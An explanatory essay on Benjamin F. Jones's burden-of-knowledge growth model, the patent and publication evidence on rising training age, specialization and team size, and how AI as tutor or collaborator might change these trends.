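# Benjamin Jones on whether AI can offset the burden of knowledge

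## The burden of knowledge and Jones's model of it

The burden of knowledge is the growing amount a person must learn before they can add to a field. The economist Benjamin F. Jones argues that as this burden rises, new researchers master a smaller part of their field and depend more on teams, and that economic growth slows as a result. His recent work asks whether artificial intelligence (AI) can offset the burden. The answer depends on how the burden arises, which Jones modeled mathematically two decades ago.

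Jones is the Gordon and Llura Gund Family Professor of Entrepreneurship at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management. Readers easily confuse him with Charles I. "Chad" Jones, a growth economist at Stanford who works on related questions. The two wrote a 2019 chapter on AI and economic growth with Philippe Aghion, which is listed in Kellogg's *Faculty Biographies*. Charles Jones also coauthored the best-known measurement of declining research productivity, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Benjamin Jones's model offers one reason why the number of researchers needed for such advances might rise.

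The model exists in two versions. In the National Bureau of Economic Research working paper *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, Jones (2005) derived six predictions from the model and then tested them on patent records. In the published article of the same title, Jones (2009) first presented six facts about inventors and then a model in which all six can emerge together. The equations and possible escapes described here follow the 2005 version.

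### Two observations

Jones starts from the observation that no one is born at the knowledge frontier, the most advanced knowledge in a field, so every innovator must spend years learning before contributing. He also observes that the frontier moves, so the distance to it can differ from one generation to the next. Newton said he had seen farther by standing on the shoulders of giants. Jones adds that an innovator must first climb the giants' backs, and that the climb can get longer.

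In *As Science Evolves, How Can Science Policy?*, Jones (2010) counted 941,000 journal articles published worldwide in 2006. The annual number was growing by about 5.5% a year, a rate at which it doubles every 13 years. If a researcher has time to absorb only a fixed number of articles, the share of the literature that one person knows shrinks by 5.5% a year. This is a rough guide at best, since much new work replaces older work that nobody then needs to read. But it shows that researchers must either study for longer or settle for knowing a smaller share of the literature.

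### What an innovator chooses to learn

In the 2005 model, each person chooses once, at birth, whether to work in production or become an innovator. Jones pictures all knowledge as a circle with a circumference of 1. An innovator picks a point on the circle as a specialty, and then a breadth of expertise, b, the share of the circle she masters. Someone with b = 1 knows everything, like the Renaissance man of the title, and a smaller b means greater specialization.

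The circle also has a depth of knowledge, D, which is how much there is to learn in each area. The total amount an innovator learns is therefore breadth times depth, bD, and her education costs

E = (bD)^ε

where ε (epsilon) sets how steeply the cost climbs with the amount learned. If ε is 2, learning twice as much costs four times as much. Depth in turn depends on how advanced the economy is:

D = X^δ

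Here X is the level of productivity, which Jones also uses to stand for the state of knowledge, and δ (delta) is the percentage by which depth rises when productivity rises by 1%.

Broad knowledge is harder to acquire, but Jones assumes that it gives innovators more facts, theories and methods to draw on, and so more or better ideas. An innovator's output is proportional to b^β, where b is the breadth of their knowledge and β (beta) measures how much breadth matters. Output also falls as more people share a specialty, because they partly duplicate one another's work. Innovators therefore avoid crowded specialties and end up spread evenly around the circle.

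The model includes teams because an innovator can have an idea without having the expertise to carry it out. Each idea requires some breadth of expertise, k, and an innovator whose own breadth, b, is smaller than k needs partners. The smallest team that can carry out the idea has k/b members, rounded up, and this is the team that forms. If everyone masters a quarter of the circle, an idea that needs 0.6 of it takes three people. If ideas are equally likely to need any breadth between 0 and 1, the average team has 2.5 members when b is one quarter and 4.5 when b falls to one eighth.

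People with narrow expertise might have only narrow ideas, which they could pursue without a team. Jones considers this possibility in an appendix, where he distinguishes an innovator's "reach", the breadth of her ideas, from her "grasp", the breadth of her expertise. In the simple case where ideas are evenly distributed, teams still grow as long as reach shrinks more slowly than grasp.

### Why expertise narrows only under a condition

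How much education will an innovator buy? She widens her expertise until a little more breadth would cost as much as it earns. Her lifetime earnings from innovation are proportional to b^β and her education cost to b^ε, so a 1% increase in breadth raises earnings by β% and cost by ε%. At the best choice these two amounts are equal in money:

β × (lifetime earnings) = ε × (education cost)

Education therefore costs the fraction β/ε of lifetime earnings, whatever the depth of knowledge. With β = 0.5 and ε = 2, that is one quarter. The working paper's appendix mistakenly inverts the related ratio of education cost to income net of education, but that ratio is constant either way. The fraction is constant because Jones chose power functions for earnings and cost, and most of his later results depend on this constancy.

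The next step links education to growth. People choose freely between production and innovation, so both careers must offer the same lifetime income, and that income grows at the economy's growth rate, g. Spending on education, as a fixed fraction, also grows at g. Because cost rises with the power ε of the amount learned, the amount that each person learns grows more slowly or faster than spending, at g/ε. Depth meanwhile grows at δg. Breadth is what remains when depth is taken out of the amount learned, so its growth rate is

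g/ε − δg = −(δ − 1/ε)g

Breadth shrinks and teams grow only if δ is greater than 1/ε, that is, only if knowledge deepens faster than the rising investment in education can cover.

In Jones's model, education rises with incomes even if the knowledge frontier stays where it is, because a growing economy makes education more rewarding. Longer training is therefore weak evidence of a rising burden on its own. It is much stronger evidence when expertise also narrows, because people who specialized more would need less education if the distance to the frontier were constant.

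Jones also extends the model to many circles, one for each field, with different depths. People move between fields until incomes are equal, and since education takes the same fraction of income in every field, innovators of the same generation get the same amount of education whatever their field. In a deep field, that education covers less breadth. Deep fields should therefore have narrower specialists and bigger teams, but not longer training. Jones tested this surprising prediction against patent records.

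### What the burden does to growth

When the economy grows at a steady rate, Jones derives that rate as

g = (1 − σ)gL / (1 − χ + β(δ − 1/ε))

The symbols are:

- g, the growth rate of productivity, and so of income per person.
- gL, the growth rate of the population.
- σ (sigma), the loss from crowding: how much an innovator's output falls as more people share her specialty.
- χ (chi), the effect of existing knowledge on an innovator's output. It is positive if past discoveries make new ones easier, and negative if they make new ones harder.
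- β, the effect of breadth on an innovator's output.
- δ, how fast depth rises with productivity.
- ε, how steeply the cost of education rises with the amount learned.

The burden of knowledge is the term β(δ − 1/ε), where δ − 1/ε is the rate at which expertise narrows per unit of growth and β is how much that narrowing reduces output. If breadth made no difference to output, β would be zero and people could specialize without slowing growth.

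For example, suppose σ, χ and β are all 0.5, ε is 2, and the population grows by 1% a year. The numerator is then 0.5%. If δ is 0.5, it equals 1/ε, so breadth is constant, the denominator is 0.5, and the economy grows by 1% a year. If δ is 1.5, the burden term is 0.5, the denominator rises to 1, and growth is only 0.5% a year. Breadth then falls by 0.5% a year, which halves it in about 140 years. A slow narrowing of expertise can therefore halve growth in the model, although these values are illustrative, not estimates.

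Growth in both cases depends on a growing population, which supplies more innovators and a larger market for their ideas. This dependence goes back to a 1995 model by Charles Jones. The burden of knowledge adds to the dependence, because the faster expertise narrows, the less growth a given increase in research effort will yield.

The equation leaves out the years that education takes. In an extension, Jones lets the length of training rise with the amount learned, so people who learn more start innovating later. Growth is then lower even if breadth stays constant, because innovators spend less of their lives innovating.

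### Fishing out

Before Jones, economists had a different explanation for declining research productivity, called "fishing out". Researchers find the easy ideas first, as anglers catch the easy fish, and the remaining ideas are harder to find. This corresponds to a negative χ in the growth equation. Fishing out would leave less to find even for someone who knew everything. The burden of knowledge can make research harder even if ideas are as plentiful as ever, because each researcher starts later or with a smaller share of the knowledge needed to find them.

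Growth figures cannot be used to distinguish the two mechanisms. In the worked example, growth halves when δ rises from 0.5 to 1.5. It also halves if δ stays at 0.5 and χ falls from 0.5 to 0, and it drops to a third of a percent if χ falls to −0.5, which is fishing out in the strict sense. Either mechanism could explain why, in the words of Jones's 2009 abstract, productivity growth "did not accelerate through the 20th century" while research effort expanded enormously.

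A rising burden of knowledge gives inventors a reason to specialize and form larger teams, while a shortage of good ideas, or "fishing out", gives them no particular reason to do either. Jones therefore looked at the careers of individual inventors instead of national totals. He did not claim to have excluded fishing out, which can operate alongside the burden of knowledge, and he left it to later research to devise a test for it at the level of individuals.

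### The escapes that Jones named

If progress inevitably increases the burden of knowledge, the model's long-run outlook is pessimistic. The 2005 paper lists several ways to avoid this outcome, but does not yet include AI.

Knowledge could become valuable enough to later innovators (a large χ) that they produce more despite their narrower expertise. The gain has to be big. In the example with δ at 1.5, χ would have to double from 0.5 to 1 just to bring growth back from 0.5% to 1%. Jones saw no sign that this happened in the 20th century, when research effort rose rapidly but productivity growth stayed flat, though he thought the balance could still shift.

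A scientific revolution could also simplify what people must learn. Jones had in mind the "paradigm shifts" described by the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, in which a new framework replaces an old one and makes much of the old learning unnecessary, so depth, D, falls. Jones describes some evidence for this from his work with the economist Bruce Weinberg on physics during the quantum revolution, usually dated from 1900 to 1927. The ages at which leading physicists received their doctorates and did their great work fell then, reached a minimum in the late 1920s, and rose again afterwards, while in other fields they rose throughout. The model gives a reason to expect such relief to be temporary. A single fall in D lets people become broader for a while, but if depth then grows as fast as before, expertise starts to narrow again.

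The remaining way to escape the burden is to transfer knowledge better from one generation to the next. If schools and universities taught more in the same time and at the same cost, people could keep up with a deeper field without narrowing. Again, a single improvement would only delay the narrowing. In the example with δ at 1.5, learning would have to become 1% more efficient every year, indefinitely, to keep breadth constant. Jones thought that the rate of transfer "probably faces physiological limits", since a human brain can take in only so much. Within those limits he saw room for policy, and mentioned teacher pay, curriculum design and whether future innovators need a liberal arts education.

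## The evidence on training, specialization and teams

If the burden of knowledge rises fast enough, inventors should train longer, specialize more narrowly and work in larger teams. Jones looked for all three trends in a database of 2.9 million US patents granted from 1963 to 1999. Inventors' names are available for the 2.1 million patents from 1975 on, which let him follow individuals from one patent to the next. He and several coauthors later extended the search to tens of millions of scientific papers.

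### Training

Patent records do not include how long an inventor studied, so Jones used age at first patent as a stand-in. The records do not include ages either, so he looked up birth dates by name and zip code on a public website, AnyBirthday.com. He found a unique match for 56,281 of the 224,152 inventors with a zip code on record.

The sample leans toward people who had worked independently at least once, because the records include a zip code only when the inventors still own the rights to their patent. Most patents belong to an employer by the time they are granted. Jones found that these inventors assigned their other patents to companies about as often as American inventors in general, and that controlling for ownership and team size hardly changed the age results.

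Jones estimated the trend from a much smaller group. The data list inventors' names only from 1975, so an apparent first patent in 1976 could be an inventor's tenth. Jones therefore kept only people who first appeared in 1985 or later, at ages 25 to 35, which left 6,541. Their average age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. It rose in 29 of 36 technological fields, although the rise was statistically significant in only 12. The age limit may hide part of the change, since it excludes anyone whose first patent was delayed past 35.

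The age at which inventors started barely differed between fields, as the model predicts. Among those who started between 23 and 33, the average was about 29 in 30 of the 36 fields, including ones as different as information storage and furniture. But averages of ages within a ten-year window can't vary much, so this agreement is weaker evidence for the model than it looks.

Jones also compared age with a direct measure of depth. He counted the patents that each patent cites, the patents that those cite, and so on, and treated the size of this "citation tree" as a sign of how much knowledge the invention built on. Inventors whose first patent had a tree one standard deviation larger were at most 0.1 years older. The measure is crude, but it can detect some effects, since it does predict team size.

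Jones found a similar delay among the most successful innovators. In a sample of 544 Nobel laureates, the age at which they did their prizewinning work rose by 5.8 years per century. For 286 inventors listed in technological almanacs, the rise was 4.9 years per century. Age at a great achievement also depends on funding, career paths and luck, so the age at which people complete doctorates is a more direct measure of training. Jones cites a 1990 report by the US National Research Council, which found that this age rose in all major fields between 1967 and 1986 because people spent longer in their doctoral programs.

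### Specialization

Jones measured specialization by how often an inventor's next patent fell into a different technological class from the last one, since a narrow specialist should find it harder to switch. He used only inventors who worked alone, because the Patent Office assigns classes to patents rather than to inventors, and a team member's next patent may be in a new class because of a colleague's expertise.

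Jones also had to correct for the data ending in 1999. Inventors who wait longer between patents switch fields more often, but someone who filed in 1997 had little time to file again before the records stopped. Without a correction, later inventors would look more specialized than they were. He therefore compared only patents filed within three years of each other and granted within three years of filing, which limited the study to 1975–1993 and to relatively fast inventors.

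In the 215,855 remaining pairs of patents, inventors switched classes 53.5% of the time. The rate fell by about 0.3 percentage points a year, or roughly 6% of its average level per decade. That proportional decline was about the same whether Jones divided technology into 6, 36 or 414 classes, and switching declined in 34 of 36 fields. The main weakness is that the measure covers only solo inventors. As teams spread, the people who still work alone may increasingly be those whose projects need only one kind of expertise, and they would switch less even if nobody's expertise had narrowed.

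A much larger study measures what researchers lose when they move. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, a *Nature* article that Jones coauthored, compared the journals cited in a new paper with those that the same researcher had cited over the previous three years. They defined the size of a "pivot" as

pivot size = 1 − (P · N) / (|P| |N|)

where P lists how often the earlier papers cited each journal and N does the same for the new paper. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. If the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions, the pivot size is 0, and if it cites none of them, the size is 1. Suppose a researcher has cited journals A and B equally often. A new paper that cites only A has a pivot size of 0.29, and one that cites B and a new journal, C, equally has a size of 0.5. For patents, the method uses technological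 classes in place of journals.

The outcome is the chance of a "hit", a work among the 5% most cited in its field and year. The August 2024 version of the study, *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology*, covers 26 million papers published from 1970 to 2015. Papers with the smallest pivots were hits 7.4% of the time, compared with 2.2% for those with the largest, a decline called the pivot penalty. For 1.8 million patents, the rate fell from 8.0% to 3.8%.

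Weaker researchers might pivot more, so Hill and colleagues also compared each researcher's papers with one another. Researchers' smallest pivots were 2.1 percentage points more likely to be hits than their other work, and their largest were 1.8 points less likely. This 3.9-point gap is three quarters of the gap in the raw data, so most of the penalty does not come from differences between people.

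The penalty has also grown steeper since the 1970s, as we would expect if expertise is narrowing. Hill and colleagues found that it steepened in 88% of scientific fields between 1970 and 2019, and in 76% of patent classes between 1980 and 2015. They estimate that in recent years, moving to a new field has been associated with a drop of about 40% in the chance of a hit.

Besides narrow expertise, reputation could help explain the penalty, because researchers who move leave behind the audience that knows them and may earn fewer citations for equally good work. When Hill and colleagues compared papers that the same person published in the same journal, where the readership is similar, the penalty was about 28% less steep. This suggests that reputation accounts for some of the penalty but not most of it. Judging by stock prices, investors, who have no stake in academic reputations, also valued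 patents with the largest pivots 29% less than those with the smallest.

*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026), a study of doctoral admissions, reports a penalty for applicants who change discipline, before they have much expertise or reputation to lose. They may lack training in the new field, which would fit the burden of knowledge. But the study also reports suggestive evidence that a recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline removed about three quarters of the penalty. A recommender can vouch for an applicant's ability but cannot supply missing training, so part of the penalty probably comes from how evaluators judge outsiders.

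Researchers also choose when to pivot, and may do so when their old ideas run out. Hill and colleagues therefore studied researchers who had cited a paper that was later retracted, excluding the paper's own authors. After the retraction, these researchers moved further from their earlier work than a matched comparison group did, and their hit rate fell. This is better evidence that pivoting causes the decline, though a retraction may also weaken the knowledge a researcher brings to the new topic.

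An evaluator for The Unjournal, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praised the data but raised other explanations, including the timing of rewards and changing journal preferences, and questioned the use of journals instead of fields to measure pivots. The study's own checks address some of these concerns, since the penalty remains when Hill and colleagues count citations over two, five or ten years, and when they measure pivots by field. These checks make the penalty hard to doubt, but they do less to explain why it has steepened, because research communities could have become less open to outsiders even if expertise had not narrowed.

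Among papers published in 2020, the penalty appeared in both large and small teams, although larger teams and teams with new coauthors had more impact on average. One might expect large teams to avoid the penalty, because in Jones's model partners supply the expertise that an individual lacks.

### Teams

The growth of teams is the best documented of the three trends. Jones found that the average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.70 in 1975 to 2.25 at the end of the 1990s, an increase of 32%. It rose in all 36 technological fields and for patents owned by companies, governments and individuals. Teams were also larger where citation trees were larger, including within the same field. For a given tree size, larger teams cited slightly less, so the pattern does not arise from large teams inflating their trees by citing more.

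Jones connects this growth in team size to a fall of about 50% in patents per American research worker since 1975. Inventors were not clearly taking longer between patents, so he suggests that the additional researchers had gone into bigger teams. Bigger teams explain only part of the fall, because a rise from 1.70 to 2.25 inventors per patent cuts patents per inventor by about a quarter, or about a third at the steeper American rate of growth.

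*The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge* (Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi, 2007) extended the count to 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents. The papers go back to 1955 in science and engineering, 1956 in the social sciences and 1975 in the arts and humanities. In science and engineering, the average number of authors per paper rose from 1.9 at the start to 3.5 in 2000, and it grew in 170 of 171 subfields. It also grew in all 54 subfields of the social sciences, where the share of papers by teams (two or more authors) rose from 17.5% in 1955 to 51.5% in 2000. In the arts and humanities, single authors still wrote more than 90% of papers.

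The table gives Wuchty and colleagues' figures for selected fields. The early period is 1955–59 for the sciences, 1956–60 for the social sciences and 1975–79 for literature. The late period is 1996–2000. The last two columns show the average citations of team papers divided by those of solo papers, so a value above 1 means that team papers were cited more.

| Field | Papers by teams, early | Papers by teams, late | Citation ratio, early | Citation ratio, late |
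|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 57% | 87% | 2.05 | 3.10 |
| Physics | 49% | 85% | 1.05 | 1.67 |
| Mathematics | 19% | 57% | 2.54 | 1.67 |
| Psychology | 33% | 72% | 0.99 | 1.99 |
| Economics | 9% | 52% | 1.37 | 1.62 |
| Political science | 5% | 17% | 4.34 | 3.54 |
| Literature | 3% | 5% | 4.61 | 5.04 |

In science and engineering as a whole, team papers received 1.7 times as many citations as solo papers in 1955 and 2.1 times as many in 2000. Excluding self-citations typically lowers the ratio by only 5% to 10%. The change is greatest among the most cited papers. In the 1950s, the most cited papers in the sciences and social sciences were more likely to come from solo authors. By the late 1990s, a team paper in science and engineering was 6.3 times as likely as a solo paper to receive at least 1,000 citations.

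Teams could have a citation advantage even if teamwork did not improve research, because promising projects may attract more collaborators and several authors can publicize a paper more widely than one. The advantage also does not show that each person achieves more. A paper with three or four authors and twice the citations of a solo paper has fewer citations per author, which is compatible with Jones's view that individuals have become less productive.

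Costly equipment, though a simpler explanation, cannot fully account for the growth of teams, because teams also grew in economics and mathematics, which use little of it. Equipment may well contribute in the laboratory sciences, since a particle accelerator or a large laboratory needs many people to run it, whatever each of them knows.

Growing fields might also produce larger teams, because more researchers allow a finer division of labor. Wuchty and colleagues tested this in science and engineering and found that a doubling of a field's size was associated with only a 2% increase in team size. They calculated that field growth could explain about 9% of the growth in team size.

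### Do the trends point to a rising burden?

Ruling out equipment and field size still leaves possible explanations other than the burden of knowledge. Critics, including Maxwell Tabarrok in the essay *Against the Burden of Knowledge*, dispute Jones's inference, and Jones himself accepts that any single piece of his evidence could have another cause.

Cheaper communication is a serious rival explanation. Email, telephone calls and air travel make it easier to work with distant colleagues, which favors larger teams. They could also encourage specialization, since a person who can easily find a partner with a missing skill has less reason to learn it. This would explain two of the three trends, larger teams and greater specialization, without any growth in knowledge.

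Cheaper communication could explain narrower specialization and larger teams, but it would not explain longer training, since narrower specialists should need less training unless the frontier of knowledge has moved. That argument depends on Jones's measure of education, however. Inventors might patent later because research jobs have become harder to get or because employers demand more credentials, and neither requires a deeper body of knowledge. Cheaper communication and a slower start to careers could then produce all three trends.

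Differences between fields support Jones's argument. Cheap communication reached every field, but teams averaged 2.90 inventors for drugs and 1.41 for amusement devices, and teams were larger in fields with larger citation trees. Anyone who rejects the burden of knowledge needs another explanation for that pattern.

Credit-seeking is another possible cause of larger teams. If each coauthor receives nearly full credit for a paper, researchers under pressure to publish gain by adding one another's names. This may have inflated author lists, particularly in biomedicine and high-energy physics, where very long lists are common. Wuchty and colleagues reply that teams grew across fields with very different authorship customs. Patents offer a further check, because US law requires applicants to name the true inventors, which makes courtesy listings less likely. Credit-seeking also would not explain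 longer training or greater specialization.

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Avi Goldfarb and Florenta Teodoridis tested the burden of knowledge more directly. Soviet mathematicians had worked in relative isolation and were far ahead in some subfields but not in others. When the Soviet Union collapsed, much of their work suddenly became available in the West, which advanced the frontier much more in some parts of theoretical mathematics than in the rest. If the burden of knowledge causes teamwork, teams should have grown more where the frontier advanced more.

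After 1990, team size did increase more in the subfields where Soviet mathematics had been strong. Researchers there also cited more Soviet work and became more specialized, as Jones's mechanism requires. Email and pressure to publish affected mathematicians in all subfields, so neither readily explains the difference. Nor do laboratories, since theoretical mathematics needs none. Many Soviet mathematicians emigrated in the same years, so such a test has to separate the effect of new knowledge from that of new colleagues and competitors. The study is nonetheless the best evidence that an advancing frontier can itself cause specialization and teamwork. It is harder to determine how much of the growth of teams in other fields has the same cause, because knowledge there usually accumulates gradually, while other conditions are also changing.

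## What Jones expects AI to do to specialization, teams and training

Twenty years after his first model, Jones discussed AI in a paper, *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025), and in an April 2026 talk (San Francisco Fed transcript, *Benjamin F. Jones*, 2026). There he describes how he expects AI to affect the breadth of knowledge behind research and the size of teams, but he does not forecast its effect on training. His first model implies an answer, although he does not draw it in either the paper or the talk.

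### What Jones says about breadth

In the talk, Jones compares research to walking down an endless corridor of closed doors. Opening a door takes effort and money, and most have little behind them, but a few lead to something as valuable as the gene-editing method CRISPR. Researchers can try the doors close to what they already know, which economists call exploiting, or walk further and explore, with less idea of what they will find.

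Jones also describes creativity as combining existing things in new ways. A hundred ingredients can form about 75 million sets of five, so nobody can try them all, and people rely on expertise to pick out the promising ones. A cook, for example, knows which spices go together but not which parts make a rocket.

On both accounts, people rely on judgment that they have only in areas they have studied, so they search near their own expertise and do worse when they move away from it. Jones interprets the pivot penalty this way. As knowledge accumulates, each person knows a smaller share of it.

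AI is less limited in this respect. Developers train large language models on text from every field, so the models have far more knowledge to combine than any researcher does, and each question costs very little to ask. In the 2025 paper, Jones wrote that this ability to combine wide-ranging knowledge may be "an essential advantage" that lets AI overcome humans' creative limits. He did not include this advantage in the paper's model, which treats creative search as one kind of research task among others.

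His main example is GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that searches for new materials. It learned from the known stable materials and proposed about ten times as many new ones that it predicted would also be stable. Jones compares this to labeling many doors at once. His other example is chemical synthesis, where AI suggests sequences of steps for making a compound, including some that chemists would find hard or costly to spot.

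These examples support only part of the argument, because GNoME and the synthesis tools search one field more widely than people can but do not combine knowledge from distant fields. Jones acknowledged in the San Francisco Fed talk that the most successful AI discovery tools so far were specialized. He is more interested in language models as a source of creativity because they can draw on very different subjects, but they also make mistakes. He can discuss quantum mechanics with ChatGPT and feel that he is learning something, but as an economist he does not know whether what it tells him is true.

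That problem is worst in fields a researcher has never studied, where breadth would help most but the researcher is least able to catch an error. Anyone can easily check some results, such as whether a program runs or crashes. To check many others, a researcher still needs some knowledge of the field or a colleague who has it.

### What Jones says about teams

When an audience member asked how AI would affect collaboration, Jones replied that "other things equal, team sizes will become smaller", because AI becomes a collaborator. Part of his reasoning is based on the burden of knowledge, which leads researchers to seek partners with expertise they lack. The Wright brothers developed their aircraft as a pair, but Jones says the engines alone of a modern jet require 30 PhD disciplines. If AI can supply some of the missing expertise, a project needs fewer people.

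Jones also sees AI as a convenient source of labor because it can work all night and doesn't need to be credited. He now gives it some jobs he might once have given to a research assistant. But an assistant who cleans data often has no expertise that the professor lacks, so replacing such an assistant with AI makes the team smaller without broadening the knowledge behind the project. Smaller teams alone are therefore weak evidence that AI has eased the burden of knowledge.

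The condition "other things equal" matters too, because researchers with broader expertise may attempt broader projects. In the simple case Jones worked out in 2005, teams would stay the same size if AI broadened people's ideas as much as their expertise.

### Have teams shrunk among researchers who use AI?

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, examined 41.3 million papers published from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences. They trained a language model to tell from a paper's title and abstract whether the research used AI, and identified about 311,000 papers that did. These papers averaged 1.33 fewer authors than the rest, a difference of 19%. Junior researchers, meaning those who had not yet led a project, accounted for two thirds of the gap, with an average of 1.99 on AI papers and 2.89 on other papers.

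Junior researchers who used AI also became project leaders sooner, after an expected 7.3 years rather than 8.7. Hao and colleagues counted people as leaders once they had been the last author on a paper, who in these sciences is usually the project's head.

AI may not be the cause of either difference. Papers that use AI tend to be computational, and analyzing an existing dataset takes fewer people than running a laboratory experiment, with or without AI. Researchers who adopt AI may also be more ambitious, or work in growing areas where they can lead projects early. Hao and colleagues found that AI users still published more and received more citations than scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause.

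Their data also provide little evidence about AI as a collaborator. Many of the papers used older techniques, such as support vector machines, which sort data into categories. Most of the careers must have begun well before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Leading a project earlier also does not mean training for less time, since people can learn just as much and still be promoted sooner.

More recent studies compare papers from before and after the release of ChatGPT. Matsui (2026), in *Return of the solo author*, analyzed a database that includes 126 million peer-reviewed papers. The share of papers with a single author had been falling for decades, but after 2022 the decline slowed or reversed in 23 of 26 fields. The change was large in computer science, mathematics and psychology, and close to zero in chemistry and physics, where many projects depend on laboratories and instruments.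 That is what we would expect if AI were replacing coauthors who write, code and analyze data. The change also appears among established authors who had previously published only with others, so new researchers do not account for it.

In *Recent Reversal in Single-Authored Papers*, Alsudais (2026) found a later and sharper reversal on the preprint server arXiv. Single-authored papers fell from 20.6% of submissions in 2015 to 10.9% in 2024, then rose slightly to 11.2% in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 they reached 17.0%, compared with 11.1% a year earlier. The share rose in all eight of the server's subject areas, so the growth of fields where people often work alone does not explain the increase. Alsudais did not test whether AI was responsible.

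Single-authored submissions were 44% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year before, and submissions with several authors were 17% higher, so solo papers have not simply replaced team papers. Many of the new solo papers may be ones that nobody would have written without AI, and some may be of little value. Matsui could not rule out that mass-produced papers contributed to the rebound in solo papers, although the rebound also appears in peer-reviewed journals.

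A study of social and behavioral scientists, *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025), also suggests that AI users are not giving up collaboration. Those who started using AI writing tools published about 13% more solo papers in 2024 and 36% more in 2025, but they also worked with more coauthors.

Among papers that still have several authors, those with strong signs of AI writing have slightly smaller teams. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?*, estimated how much of the text AI had modified in 144,930 such papers from PLOS and Nature journals. They matched papers published after ChatGPT's release by journal, discipline and the authors' earlier records. Papers with strong signs of AI writing averaged 6.13 authors and the others 6.39, a gap of 4%. Zhang and colleagues caution that their measure may partly reflect authors' command of English.

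Language may be part of the explanation. *Changes in Manuscript Length, Research Team Size, and International Collaboration* (2026) reports that, in PLOS ONE, teams whose first author came from a non-native English-speaking background shrank after 2022, and collaboration with native speakers declined. If some of those colleagues had mainly helped with the English, AI could replace them without broadening anyone's scientific knowledge.

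These studies provide better evidence that AI does work coauthors used to do than that it supplies knowledge they used to bring. Matsui found that in papers after 2022, researchers who wrote alone covered a 23% narrower range of subjects than those who wrote with others, and stayed just as close to their earlier collaborative work. If they use AI, they seem to use it to do familiar kinds of research without help. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) offers some evidence for Jones's other reason. It suggests that scientists increasingly combine knowledge from several fields while relying less on collaborators from those fields.

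Teams have also changed how they divide their work. Bianchini and Coroama (2026), in *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, studied 117,211 PLOS ONE papers that list who did what. After ChatGPT's release, fewer people took part in each activity than the earlier trend predicted, and each author performed a narrower range of activities. The change was concentrated in teams whose members had never worked together.

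Researchers can do fewer kinds of work, which looks like more specialization, without having narrower knowledge. A researcher who handles the whole analysis with AI's help and leaves the writing to a colleague may draw on more fields than before. Bianchini and Coroama therefore do not contradict Jones, whose argument concerns what people know.

### What Jones's first model implies about training

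If AI makes learning cheaper, we might expect researchers to train for less time. In the basic version of Jones's first model, they learn more instead. To represent cheaper learning, we can multiply his formula for the cost of education by a factor c:

E = c(bD)^ε

As before, b is breadth, D is depth and ε is how steeply the cost rises. The factor c starts at 1 and falls if, for example, AI tutors let people learn the same material for less money.

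Whatever c is, innovators still spend the same fraction of their lifetime earnings on education, and free choice of career still keeps their income level with that of production workers. If AI does not at first change what production workers expect to earn, spending on education, E, stays the same too. Rearranging the formula gives the breadth that this spending buys:

b = (E/c)^(1/ε) / D

Suppose c falls to a quarter of its previous value and ε is 2. Breadth then doubles, because it is multiplied by the square root of 4. If each innovator previously mastered a quarter of all knowledge, each now masters half for the same money. If ideas are still assumed to be spread evenly, the average team shrinks from 2.5 people to 1.5, and half of all ideas need only one person.

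Innovators spend the savings on learning more broadly, because breadth raises their earnings and has become cheaper to acquire. If β, the effect of breadth on output, is 0.5, a person with sole access to the cheaper learning would spend 59% more on education than before. When everyone has access, more people become innovators, and crowding brings spending back to its old level. Cheaper learning reduces spending only when innovators have mastered everything. That would require c to fall below one sixteenth if breadth started at one quarter.

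Spending is not the same as time, however. In Jones's extension of the model, where education delays the start of a career, the length of training is

T = α ln(bD)

where α (alpha) sets how much time learning takes. The effect of AI then depends on which cost it reduces:

- **Money.** If c falls to a quarter and α does not change, people learn twice as much, and training gets longer by 0.69α. With α at 3 years, that is about two extra years.
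- **Time.** If α halves and c does not change, training gets shorter. Someone who would have trained for six years needs just over three. People learn slightly more because their time in education costs them less, but with the values used here and a 2% yearly risk of death, this uses up little of the time saved.
- **Both.** The same person trains for about four years and ends up with roughly twice the breadth.

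These calculations treat AI as a tutor. Jones's remarks about AI as a collaborator suggest a different change to the model, in which AI supplies knowledge that the researcher never learns. Suppose the cost of learning stays the same, but AI lets each innovator work across an extra quarter of the circle of knowledge. Output then depends on b + 0.25 instead of b. Further learning adds less to what an innovator can already do, so people learn less. The table compares the two cases, with β at 0.5, ε at 2 and lifetime incomes unchanged.

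| Case | Breadth the person learns | Breadth including AI | Spending on education | Average team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.25 | 0.25 | 100 | 2.5 |
| AI as tutor: learning costs a quarter as much | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100 | 1.5 |
| AI as collaborator: AI covers an extra 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 29 | 1.8 |

Teams shrink whether AI acts as a tutor or a collaborator, but a tutor makes people's expertise broader, while a collaborator makes it narrower and reduces their education. We therefore cannot infer changes in training from team size alone. The collaborator case assumes that people can rely on AI in areas they have not studied, which Jones doubts they can do with language models. If they have to learn enough to check the AI's answers, their education will shrink by less.

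AI could also make learning harder. Junior researchers learn to write and analyze data partly by doing these jobs for senior colleagues, and Matsui warns that they may learn less this way if the seniors use AI instead. In the model, this would raise c, and innovators would spend as much on education as before but end up with narrower expertise.

Like the other one-off escapes, even making learning much easier would only delay the narrowing of expertise. In the earlier example, with δ at 1.5 and growth of 0.5% a year, the gain from cutting c to a quarter of its value would last about 140 years. At 2% growth it would last only 35, so if AI sped up growth, the gain would run out sooner.

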